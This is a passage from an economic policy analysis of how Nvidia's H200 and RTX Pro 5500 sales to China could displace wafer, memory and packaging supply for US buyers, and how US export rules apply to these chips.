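The formula assumes the price rises until supply and demand match, but TSMC does not set its wafer prices that way. On the January call, chief financial officer Wendell Huang called its pricing "strategic, not opportunistic" and said price increases in the previous few years had only covered rising costs. In July, on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers could not survive it. TSMC was instead working with customers to allocate wafers among different types of processor. IFP cites reports of customers offering double the normal price to secure supply, which also suggests normal prices were well below what some buyers would pay.

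When a supplier rations its output at a fixed price, elasticities no longer determine the displacement rate. Suppose a foundry can make 100 wafers a month and its customers want 130 at the current price. If it gives 10 wafers to an export order, the other customers receive 90 instead of 100, so the displacement rate is 1. The formula would give 0.5 if *S* and *D* were equal, but because the price has not moved, the foundry has no reason to make more and customers have no reason to want less.

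Contracts can also reduce the displacement rate to zero, even when the factory is full. Suppose Nvidia has paid for 10 wafers that it cannot use for its newer chips, and the contract does not allow TSMC to sell them to anyone else. Nvidia can make H200s from them without taking supply from another buyer. The same would be true of surplus memory stacks that Nvidia could not otherwise use or return. To estimate the rate, officials therefore need to see the contracts, including any terms on cancellation and resale.

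The formula works better for memory, where prices have risen much more. In July, Wei joked that he envied a memory company's 86 per cent gross margin. But suppliers had already sold their 2026 output when Nvidia was building H200s for China, so within the year the memory market probably worked more like rationing. A displacement rate close to 1 is therefore a fair assumption for early 2026, except for any memory Nvidia could not have used elsewhere.

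### If logic or packaging is scarcer than memory

IFP's ratio of 0.75 applies only if memory limits production. An H200 contains one logic die, while a B200 contains two of about the same size. If logic dies limit production instead, 100,000 H200s displace only 50,000 B200s.

A rough estimate for packaging can start from the area the parts cover. If a logic die takes up 800 square millimetres and a memory stack 110, the parts of an H200 cover about 1,460 square millimetres and those of a B200 about 2,480, a ratio of 0.59. This doesn't account for the gaps between parts or the different types of CoWoS the two chips use.

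| Binding input | Input ratio | B200s displaced by 100,000 H200s | US speed lost per unit China gains, US share 100% | Same, US share 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory stacks | 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 | 75,000 | 1.71 | 1.28 |
| Packaging area | 1,460 ÷ 2,480 = 0.59 | 59,000 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| Logic silicon | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50 | 50,000 | 1.14 | 0.85 |

All the rows assume a displacement rate of 1. At a rate of 0.5, the figures in the last three columns would be half as large, and China would gain more than the United States lost in every case.

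TSMC has named different bottlenecks at different times. In January 2026 Wei said that the bottleneck for AI was TSMC's wafer supply, and in July he said that packaging was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. He had an obvious reason to talk about TSMC's own products, and memory may have been in even shorter supply. But his remarks show that memory was not the only serious limit.

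This creates a problem for IFP's estimate, because IFP argues that all three inputs were short in 2026. Suppose Nvidia has no spare logic, memory or packaging and cancels 100,000 H200s. The freed memory would be enough for 75,000 more B200s, but the freed logic capacity would yield dies for only 50,000, so 200,000 memory stacks would be left over. Another company could use those stacks only if it had spare dies and packaging of its own.

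If all three inputs were equally tight, the US loss was at most about 1.14 times China's gain in FP8 speed, and with a US share of 75 per cent it was smaller than China's gain. IFP's figure of 75,000 holds only if memory was scarce and Nvidia had enough of everything else. That is possible, because the wafer shortage was worst at 3nm and the B200 does not use that process. But if Nvidia made the H200s from dies left over from earlier production, cancelling them would have freed no wafer capacity.

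### Counting memory stacks or memory dies

IFP's method probably overstates the loss of US chips for the many newer chips that use 12-Hi memory. It divides the number of memory stacks in an H200 by the number in the other chip, regardless of stack height, but a 12-Hi stack contains 50% more DRAM dies than an 8-Hi stack.

The B300, Nvidia's name for its Blackwell Ultra chip, has eight 12-Hi stacks. The two ways of counting give different results:

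| Method | H200 | B300 | Input ratio | US speed lost per unit China gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting stacks | 6 | 8 | 0.75 | 1.71 |
| Counting memory dies | 6 × 8 = 48 | 8 × 12 = 96 | 0.50 | 1.14 |

The last column assumes a displacement rate of 1 and a US share of 100 per cent. It uses the FP8 speed of 4,500 TFLOPS that IFP's 2025 study gives for the B300. With a US share of 75 per cent, the figure for memory dies falls to 0.85.

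The same correction applies to any chip with 12-Hi memory. IFP estimates that each H200 deprives the United States of nearly twice as much computing power as China gains if it displaces AMD's MI355X or Amazon's Trainium3, and close to 2.6 times as much if it displaces Microsoft's Maia 200. All three use 12-Hi memory, so counting dies cuts these ratios by a third, to about 1.3 and 1.7. IFP also warns that the comparisons are approximate because AMD and Amazon measure speed in a slightly different 8-bit format.

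The right method depends on which step in memory production is the bottleneck. If DRAM wafers are scarce, it makes sense to count dies. The same is roughly true if bonding machines are scarce, because a taller stack has more layers to bond. Counting stacks would make sense only if the bottleneck were a step that takes the same time for every stack, such as some kinds of testing.

Taller stacks are also harder to make. If each layer has a 99 per cent chance of bonding correctly and one failure ruins the stack, about 92 per cent of 8-Hi stacks and 89 per cent of 12-Hi stacks work. That would lower the ratio for the B300 from 0.50 to 0.48.

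Cancelling an H200 yields no extra B300s once suppliers have stacked its memory, so both methods and the 0.50 ratio apply only to future production.

### Who bears the loss

IFP describes two ways in which Nvidia could obtain the inputs for H200s, with different losers.

In the first scenario, Nvidia makes H200s with capacity and memory it has already booked, so it makes fewer Blackwells and Rubins. According to IFP, every major US cloud provider and leading AI lab is a customer for these chips, so any of them could face a delay. The effect on each would depend on its contract with Nvidia.

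In the second scenario, Nvidia secures more capacity from suppliers that are already full, and other chip designers get less. Google and Amazon order some of their chips through design companies such as Broadcom and Marvell, which book TSMC capacity for them. If Broadcom lost capacity, Google might receive fewer TPU v7s, and so might the companies that use Google's chips, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. If the H200s took scarce wafers, Apple could lose capacity too, and buyers of iPhones and Macs would wait longer.

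The choice of scenario may affect which companies lose chips more than it affects the total computing power lost. Google's TPU v7, like the B200, has eight 8-Hi stacks, and the two are about equally fast in FP8. If 400,000 of the 600,000 stacks in 100,000 H200s were taken from Nvidia's B200 production and the other 200,000 from Google's TPU production, the loss would be 50,000 B200s and 25,000 TPUs, again 75,000 chips of similar speed.

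The first scenario is less likely when memory is scarce, because Nvidia would earn less per memory stack from H200s sold to China than from B200s. In IFP's 2025 figures, renting a B200 server cost about 57 per cent more than renting an H200 server. If purchase prices differ in the same proportion and an H200 costs $27,000, a B200 costs about $42,000, or roughly $5,300 per memory stack. An H200 sold to China brings in $4,500 per stack, or about $3,400 if the US government's 25 per cent share comes out of Nvidia's revenue.

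This compares revenue, not profit, and a B200 costs more to make. It still suggests that Nvidia would have given up B200s for H200s stack for stack only if it valued the Chinese market for other reasons, such as keeping customers from switching to Huawei. The more ordinary explanation is that some of the H200's inputs were of little use for Nvidia's newer chips, which would mean a displacement rate below 1.

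### Why a delay is not a permanent loss

IFP writes that H200 production could "delay" 75,000 B200s, not that the United States would never get them. IFP estimates that Nvidia had made 3.1 million Blackwells by the end of 2025. If Nvidia made nearly all of them that year, it was making roughly 260,000 a month, and 75,000 B200s are about nine days of production. At that rate, the 250,000 H200s made by early March would have delayed Blackwells by about three weeks, or less if Nvidia was making Blackwells faster by then.

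A short delay can still matter if it affects everyone in a long queue. As long as the shortage lasts, US companies together have fewer chips installed than they otherwise would. The gap closes only when supply catches up with demand, or customers cancel their orders or move to a newer chip.

One way to account for time is to multiply each country's gain or loss by how long it lasts. Suppose the United States has 56,250 fewer B200s for two years, until supply catches up, and China uses 100,000 H200s for four years. The US loss is 1.28 times China's gain before accounting for duration and 0.64 times after. If the shortage also lasted four years, the ratio would be 1.28.

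The length of the shortage therefore matters as much as the displacement rate. In January Wei hoped the gap between supply and demand would narrow in 2028 and 2029. In July he expected demand to remain very strong until 2029 or 2030, though he was unsure whether it would dip before then. If he is right, some delays could last for most of a chip's useful life, which would make them nearly as harmful as a permanent loss.

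The calculation assumes that computing power is equally valuable in every year. But to a company racing to release a new AI model, nine days could matter more than an extra year of use later. China's gain can also arrive late, as it did for the H200s left idle in Hong Kong.

### Whether Chinese demand adds capacity

Over several years, exports might pay for factories that nobody would otherwise have built, which would lower the displacement rate. The rate is 1 when the supply elasticity is zero, 0.5 when it equals the demand elasticity, and 0.25 when it is three times the demand elasticity. No published estimates of these elasticities seem to exist for HBM or advanced wafers, so the best evidence is how TSMC decides what to build.

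TSMC cannot expand supply quickly. In January Wei said that a new factory takes two to three years to build and, in remarks quoted by SemiWiki, another one to two years to reach full production. He expected the $52 billion to $56 billion that TSMC then planned to invest in 2026 to add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027, with most of the benefit in 2028 and 2029. In the meantime, TSMC was relying on higher productivity and on moving capacity between processes.

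TSMC's investment does respond to demand. The company spent $40.9 billion in 2025. In July it raised its 2026 budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion and announced another $100 billion for factories in Arizona. Wei said the most important reason for the larger budget was growing demand, though rising equipment prices also contributed. Because TSMC did this without large increases in its wafer prices, an elasticity based on price alone would understate how much it expands in the long run.

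It is harder to say whether Chinese orders for H200s would have the same effect. Chinese demand did not come up on either the January or the July call. Wei attributed the expansion mainly to AI demand from cloud companies and said the new investment in Arizona was for leading US customers.

How much Chinese orders displace other buyers depends largely on what limits TSMC's expansion. If TSMC is already building as fast as it can, more orders from China cannot speed it up, and they will displace other buyers until the shortage ends. Wei's statements that TSMC was bringing new factories into use "as fast as possible" support this view. If TSMC is holding back because it fears building too much, reliable Chinese demand could lead it to build more. Other statements by Wei support this second view. He said in January that careless investment would be a "big disaster", and he explained in July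 that TSMC does not simply add up its customers' forecasts because the total would be too high. The budget increase in July suggests that TSMC had at least some room to expand when it became more confident about demand.

Even on the second view, H200 orders were a poor reason to build a factory. The US and Chinese governments could each stop the trade, and between December 2025 and November 2026 Nvidia started, halted and restarted production, then stopped shipments. TSMC also checks the progress of its customers' data centres to make sure its chips will not end up in storage, so it would have had good reason to give less weight to orders for chips that later sat in Hong Kong.

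Nvidia's Hopper sales to China were also small, at $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026, or about 2 per cent of its revenue. TechInsights put potential Chinese demand at $40 billion to $50 billion, around a tenth of Nvidia's annual revenue at that quarter's rate. If Nvidia could have counted on demand of that size for several years, it might have booked more capacity, and TSMC and the memory makers might have built some of it. A trade open for only a few months at a time is much less likely to have that effect.

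Lasting demand for H200s could also preserve old capacity instead of adding new. TSMC is building new factories for 3nm and 2nm chips, not for the 4nm process the H200 uses. Continued H200 production could delay the conversion of 4nm lines and encourage TSMC to keep CoWoS-S packaging lines that it would otherwise convert to CoWoS-L for newer US chips, as IFP notes. Steady Chinese orders might therefore lead Nvidia's suppliers to build more in total while slowing the supply of the chips US customers want most.

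## Chinese orders for the RTX Pro 5500 in late 2026

While H200s were piling up in Hong Kong, Chinese technology companies ordered millions of a weaker Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 5500. It is a graphics card for workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers and film studios use. It contains no HBM and almost certainly needs no CoWoS packaging, so it competes only weakly for manufacturing capacity with the AI chips that US companies were waiting for. But it uses the same logic chip as Nvidia's best gaming card, so the Chinese orders could well reduce the supply of gaming and workstation cards to US buyers. The January rule does not protect those buyers, because the card apparently needs no export licence.

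### Orders and expected deliveries

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards at about $11,400 each, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded six million. Nvidia told customers it could not guarantee delivery because the orders were far larger than its planned production.

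The companies want the cards mainly for inference. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that they had shown little interest in a similar card, the RTX 6000D, a year earlier because they hoped Washington would allow better chips, a hope that had since faded.

Nvidia planned to send samples in December 2026 and start commercial deliveries in the first quarter of 2027. In November, Bloomberg reported that Chinese buyers expected to receive only about 1 per cent of their orders within four months, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026). One large buyer projected total deliveries of 700,000 by the end of 2027.

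The table converts these figures into TSMC wafers and into memory for the RTX 5090, Nvidia's best gaming card. It assumes 60 usable chips per wafer, which is plausible for a chip of about 750 square millimetres.

| Quantity | Cards | Wafers | RTX 5090s the same memory would supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese deliveries expected within four months | About 60,000 | 1,000 | 160,000 |
| Chinese deliveries projected by the end of 2027 | 700,000 | 12,000 | 1.8 million |
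| Most that Nvidia could make worldwide in 2027 | 3 million | 50,000 | 7.9 million |
| All Chinese orders | 6 million | 100,000 | 15.8 million |

The six million orders are weak evidence about diversion, because only the cards Nvidia produces use capacity. The orders probably also exceed real demand. One of Reuters' sources said partners might receive 5 to 10 per cent of what they requested, and a company that expects such a small share has a reason to ask for more than it needs.

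The estimates are also hard to combine. If Nvidia made three million cards in 2027 and sent 700,000 to China, more than three-quarters would go to buyers elsewhere. Three million is more likely a maximum that Nvidia does not expect to reach.

### Why the supply certification does not apply

Reuters calls the card "export-compliant" and contrasts it with the H200, which needs a licence. Radar Digital reports that the card is not subject to the restrictions on Nvidia's B300. Neither outlet says outright that the card needs no licence, but their reports and the card's specifications suggest that it doesn't.

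The RTX Pro 5500 has a memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes a second (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*). The restrictions that stopped the H20 set a limit of about 1,400, according to press reports in 2025, so Nvidia probably chose the card's bandwidth to stay just below it.

Computing speed is less straightforward. BIS's main control on AI chips, as written in 2023, exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800. The RTX Pro 5500's TPP can be estimated from the related RTX Pro 5000, which has 14,080 processing cores and performs 2,142 trillion operations per second, according to Wccftech.

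1. The RTX Pro 5500 has 21,760 cores. At the same speed per core, it would perform about 3,310 trillion operations per second.
2. Nvidia's figure assumes a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the count. Export rules ignore the shortcut, which leaves about 1,655 trillion.
3. These are 4-bit operations, so the TPP would be 1,655 × 4, or about 6,600.

That is well above 4,800, so if the card needs no licence, Nvidia has probably slowed down the card's AI calculations, as it did with earlier chips for China.

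As worded, the exemption also depends on how Nvidia designs and markets the card, not on how buyers use it. Nvidia describes the card as designed for rack-mounted workstations, according to 中华网's *84GB GDDR7！英伟达RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell专业显卡登场* (2026), a Chinese news report. ByteDance and Alibaba presumably want to run AI models on the cards in data centres.

Nvidia does not have to certify supply unless it applies for a licence, however much capacity the cards use. The 50 per cent cap does not apply either. Even if Nvidia applied for an H200 licence in the same month, its promises would cover only exports "authorized by this license", as IFP quotes the rule. Nvidia could promise that H200 exports would not delay a US customer's order and then delay the same order by making RTX Pro 5500s.

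The rule could leave a large amount of computing power uncovered. With a TPP just under 4,800, the card would perform about 600 trillion operations per second in FP8, about 30% of the H200's speed. Six million cards would equal about 1.8 million H200s, more than twice the number that IFP thinks Nvidia could export under the cap. One buyer's projection of 700,000 cards would equal about 210,000 H200s.

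The bills in Congress would have only partly closed this gap. The Senate version of the GAIN AI Act would probably have covered the card, but the House version exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres. McGuire describes the December 2026 defence bill as a ban on exporting Blackwell chips, which could cover the RTX Pro 5500, a Blackwell product, depending on how the final text defines the banned chips. The June version of the AI OVERWATCH Act set its ban at a TPP of 21,000, far above the card's TPP. BIS could act without Congress by telling Nvidia that the card needs a licence, as the government did with the H20 in April 2025.

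### Which inputs the card shares

The card has 84 gigabytes of GDDR7, a type of memory made for graphics cards. *Nvidia built a 600 W workstation monster with 84 GB of memory* (Udinmwen, 2026) counts 28 memory chips. GDDR7 chips sit on the circuit board around the processor and connect to it through ordinary wiring, so the card doesn't need the interposer that CoWoS provides.

The RTX Pro 5500 uses the GB202 logic chip in the same configuration as the RTX 5090, according to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*. FPSBench's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 5000 Blackwell* lists the RTX Pro 5000, which also uses the GB202, as a 5nm product. FPSBench is not an official source, but the label fits Nvidia's other Blackwell chips, which TSMC makes on 4nm processes in its 5nm family.

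The closest competition is therefore among Nvidia's own graphics cards. A GB202 used in an RTX Pro 5500 can't go into an RTX 5090, which IFP calls unit rivalry. The RTX Pro 5500 competes less directly with the RTX Pro 6000, a more powerful workstation card that uses more of the chip's processing units, because some chips with too many defects for the RTX Pro 6000 would still work in an RTX Pro 5500.

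The RTX Pro 5500 shares logic production lines with the B200 and B300, but no finished parts. The B300 has two logic dies of about 800 square millimetres each, so the 750 square millimetres of logic silicon in one RTX Pro 5500 is about 47% of what a B300 needs. Memory production overlaps less. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make both GDDR7 and HBM, but they cannot turn a finished GDDR7 chip into part of an HBM stack. If a gigabyte of HBM takes up three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of GDDR7, the wafer area used for the card's 84 gigabytes would yield 28 gigabytes of HBM, about a tenth of what a B300 contains.

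| Product displaced by 100,000 RTX Pro 5500s | If logic is the binding input | If memory is the binding input |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 (32 GB) | 100,000 | 262,500 |
| RTX Pro 6000 (96 GB) | Up to 100,000 | 87,500 |
| B300 (288 GB of HBM) | 47,000 | About 10,000, after memory makers change production |

Each figure is an upper limit, because it assumes that all the inputs would otherwise have gone into the product in that row. The B300 row also assumes that Nvidia has enough of everything else the chip needs.

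### Whether those inputs are scarce

Nvidia cannot make as many of these cards as its customers want, but that alone does not show which input is scarce, because its planned production is partly a choice. Radar Digital reports that Nvidia prioritizes its more advanced and profitable processors. Stan writes that two of Reuters' sources expected Nvidia to give much of its TSMC capacity to Rubin from 2027.

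Like the H200, the RTX Pro 5500 could reduce Rubin's supply of wafers only by delaying the conversion of older lines to 3nm. However, the cards would need relatively few wafers. Making three million in a year would take about 4,200 wafers a month. IFP cites estimates that TSMC could start 140,000 to 200,000 3nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, so the cards would use the equivalent of 2 to 3 per cent of that capacity. Delivering 700,000 cards to China would use the equivalent of less than 1 per cent.

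The evidence that 4nm wafers are scarce is also out of date. The forecasts IFP cited in March ended in mid-2026, and Nvidia will make most of the cards for China in 2027. Rising demand for AI chips makes spare capacity unlikely, but some lines may become less busy as Nvidia's customers move from Blackwell to Rubin.

There is better evidence of a memory shortage, which was the reported reason for Nvidia's expected cuts to gaming cards in 2026. Each RTX Pro 5500 has more than two and a half times as much memory as an RTX 5090. If Nvidia could not buy enough GDDR7 for its gaming cards, making hundreds of thousands of RTX Pro 5500s would make those cards even scarcer.

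### Who would otherwise receive them

Prices give some idea of what Nvidia would do with the inputs if China did not order the card. The silicon in one B200 would make about 2.1 RTX Pro 5500s, worth about $24,000 at the Chinese price. A B200 sells for roughly $42,000, based on the estimate used earlier for the H200. These figures are revenue, not profit, and the B200 needs expensive memory and packaging, but Nvidia probably still earns more from a wafer of B200s whenever it has the HBM and packaging to finish them. When it lacks either, it can use the wafer for graphics cards without reducing the supply of AI chips.

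The RTX Pro 5500 sells for far more than the RTX 5090, a gaming card with the same logic chip that launched at $1,999. Even per gigabyte of memory, the Chinese price of the RTX Pro 5500 is more than twice as high, at about $136 against $62. The RTX 5090 may have sold for much more than its launch price by late 2026, which would narrow the gap, but Nvidia would still have a strong reason to favour the workstation card. Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090* presents the RTX Pro 5500 as a choice to favour workstation cards over gaming cards.

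Nvidia has a strong financial reason to make RTX Pro 5500s instead of gaming cards, whether the buyer is in China or the United States, whereas it had little financial reason to give up B200s for H200s.

The people most likely to lose supply are therefore gamers, followed by users of other workstation cards. Some AI companies could also be affected, because Nvidia sells a server version of the RTX Pro 6000 for data centres, including for AI, and a US company that cannot get a B300 might buy that instead. The US share of the world's installed AI computing power, roughly 75 per cent according to IFP, is a poor guide to who would lose gaming cards, because buyers of those cards are spread across many more countries.

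Each RTX Pro 5500 made from wafers that would otherwise have become B200s would displace 0.47 of a B200. The United States would lose about 2,100 TFLOPS in FP8, while China would gain at most about 600. The US loss would be 3.5 times China's gain, twice the ratio IFP calculated for the H200. On these figures, the United States would lose more computing power than China gained if just 28 per cent of the wafers would otherwise have gone into B200s for US customers. The true share is probably lower while HBM and packaging limit B200 production, but it could rise if those shortages eased before the wafer shortage did.

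For now, Nvidia seems to be making Chinese buyers wait while it prioritises other products. Expected deliveries of about 1 per cent in four months do not suggest that it is putting China ahead of its US customers. But these deliveries could still displace supply to other customers, since even 60,000 cards use chips and memory that Nvidia could sell elsewhere.

Making such a card at another foundry would reduce the competition further. If Samsung made the logic chip, for instance, TSMC's customers would lose no wafers, although Samsung's foundry customers might. The card would still need GDDR7, so changing foundries would not help gamers if memory was the scarce input.

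Exports of finished cards could also divert supply, because the RTX Pro 5500 has a market outside China. TechRadar found it listed at $17,999 in November, almost 60 per cent above the $11,400 price in the Chinese orders. Part of the difference is probably a discount for orders of a million cards, and part is the retailer's margin. But some US workstation users would surely buy at $11,400, and if they could not get that price, the Chinese sales would count as inventory diversion under IFP's one-buyer standard. If the Chinese government, which wants companies to use domestic chips for inference, blocked the cards, Nvidia could limit its losses by selling many of them to workstation users in the US and elsewhere. It could not do that with most of its H20s.
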